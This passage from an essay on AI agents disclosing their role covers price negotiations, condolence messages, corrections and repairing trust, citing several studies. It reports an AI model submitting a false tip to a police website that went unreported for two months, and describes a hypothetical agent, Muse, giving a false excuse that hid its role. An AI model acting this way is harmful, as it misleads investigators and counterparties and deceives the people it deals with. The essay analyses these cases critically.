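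The drivers' response is only indirect evidence of how restaurants would respond, because the drivers were considering work and restaurant staff are trying to fill tables. Nobody seems to have measured how often restaurants refuse openly identified AI callers compared with human callers.

The experimental evidence on price negotiations is more direct and counts against the user. Godazgar and colleagues found a similar gap whether they described the AI as independent or as acting for a person. A user could reasonably object that disclosure exposes them to prejudice. They could argue that someone with a foreign name does nothing wrong by signing messages with initials to avoid worse offers, and that someone with an agent should not have to announce it either.

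The comparison is partly right, since a seller who adds $20 merely because the buyer uses AI is treating that buyer unfairly. But a seller can have good reasons to deal differently with an agent that don't apply to a buyer with a foreign name. The agent may be haggling with fifty other sellers at the same time, it doesn't get tired, and its user may not know what it has agreed to. I would still favour disclosure, even though some users will be treated unfairly because of it. A marketplace that required every agent to identify itself would at least stop honest users from losing out to dishonest ones.

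An agent that discloses it is an AI can still refuse bad terms. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people considered it no less appropriate for an AI to refuse an offer than for a human to do so. The agent can therefore identify itself, keep its user's limit private and turn down a poor offer without breaking any norm that the experiment detected. Sood would let an agent negotiate within a price range the user has set, but would not let it arrange an in-person pickup. That restriction makes sense for both the buyer and the seller.

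Disclosure can't fix a condolence message sent by an agent, because the message is supposed to show that the user thought about the loss. "I'm Sam's AI assistant, and Sam is so sorry about your mother" is honest about who is writing, but it is worse than silence if Sam doesn't know that she has died. The agent can help by telling Sam the news and leaving him to write, even if he writes only two clumsy lines. Sarah Newman of Harvard University's metaLAB told the Associated Press, in an article republished by ABC News, that personal messages "don't need to be perfect", and that their flaws are part of what makes them endearing.

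Newman's test for personal messages is whether the sender would be comfortable telling the recipient about the AI. It works well for someone with dyslexia who dictates their own thoughts for a letter of sympathy and has an AI correct the spelling. Most people would happily admit to that, so there is little reason to add a notice to the letter. But the test can mislead, because a shy writer may be embarrassed about innocent help and a thoughtless one may be comfortable with anything. It may be better to ask whether the recipient would feel that the sender meant the words.

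### What a late correction should contain

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes such incidents. They happened while the company was testing its models or using them internally, so no customer had sent the agent. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

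The AI here was not a friend or a bargaining partner, and the police had more urgent concerns than feeling deceived. A false tip can waste an investigator's time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. To undo that kind of harm, a correction should contain

- the exact text, time and reference number of the message, so that the recipient can find it and any copies
- which statements are false, and which nobody has checked
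- that an AI sent it, who was running the AI, and whether any person had seen the message
- when the sender discovered the problem, and why discovering and reporting it took so long
- whether the AI sent anything else to the same recipient or to others
- the name of a person to contact, and an offer to put right any damage.

This list is a judgment about what recipients need, since no experiment has compared such corrections. The police could have acted on the first two items at once, so a company should send those the day it finds the false tip and explain the causes later. The "two-month delay" combines two failures, finding the tip late and reporting it late, which need different remedies. Regular checks of an agent's outgoing messages would help a company find a false tip sooner, and a fixed deadline would make it report the tip promptly.

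One question collected by El Ali and colleagues is when users need to disclose AI, with the note "Consider continued influence effect". This effect is closely related to the belief perseverance described earlier. A detective may go on suspecting someone after forgetting where the idea came from. A correction should therefore identify the conclusions that the false message might have supported, so that the recipient can reconsider them too. In the experiments by Ross and colleagues, a debriefing that explained how beliefs persist worked better than one that only revealed the deception.

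Muse handled disclosure badly in Usman's case. Its apology that the seller had "got tied up" was another false statement, since Robb didn't know anyone was coming, and it gave Usman an ordinary explanation that made the truth harder to guess. Robb's own message a day later was much better because it came from the person responsible for the listing and explained the AI's part in the mix-up.

Nobody seems to have tested which apologies or remedies restore trust after someone has hidden their use of an AI. Older research suggests that trust will be hard to repair after deliberate concealment. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow had people play a money game over several rounds with a partner who treated them badly and then behaved well. Trust recovered when the partner had only been selfish, but it never fully recovered when the partner had also deceived them, even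 after an apology, a promise to change and a run of good behaviour.

The reason for the failure also matters. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial when people blamed a lack of competence, but worse when they blamed a lack of integrity. An apology admits the fault, and people forgive a mistake more readily than dishonesty. Robb could truthfully apologise for not supervising Muse properly. A user who told an agent to pose as human has no equally good option, because an apology confirms the dishonesty and a denial would be another lie. (Kim and colleagues also found that denying guilt backfired when evidence of it later emerged.)

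A user who apologizes for an agent's mistake should accept responsibility, even though blaming the agent will be tempting. In a 2016 study of what makes apologies effective, Lewicki, Polin and Lount found that people cared most about an acknowledgement of responsibility, followed by an offer of repair. "I let an AI answer for me and didn't check what it told you" discloses the AI's role and accepts responsibility, while "My AI did it" may be true but only discloses the AI's role. The user should also write the apology personally, because people react badly to apologies written by AI.

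Researchers could test these ideas by telling everyone late about a hidden AI and varying what comes next. One group would hear only the fact, another would also get an apology, and a third would get an apology and a practical remedy, such as a refund. A group that knew from the start would supply U. If L is the average trust rating after the bare fact and R the average after an attempted repair, the share of the concealment penalty that the repair recovers is

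(R − L) / (U − L).

In the first section's invented ratings, U = 5.2 and L = 4.6, so an apology that raised trust to 4.9 would recover half of the penalty. The researchers should measure trust again a week later and give participants a real chance to deal with the same partner, because people may accept an apology out of politeness and still choose another partner.
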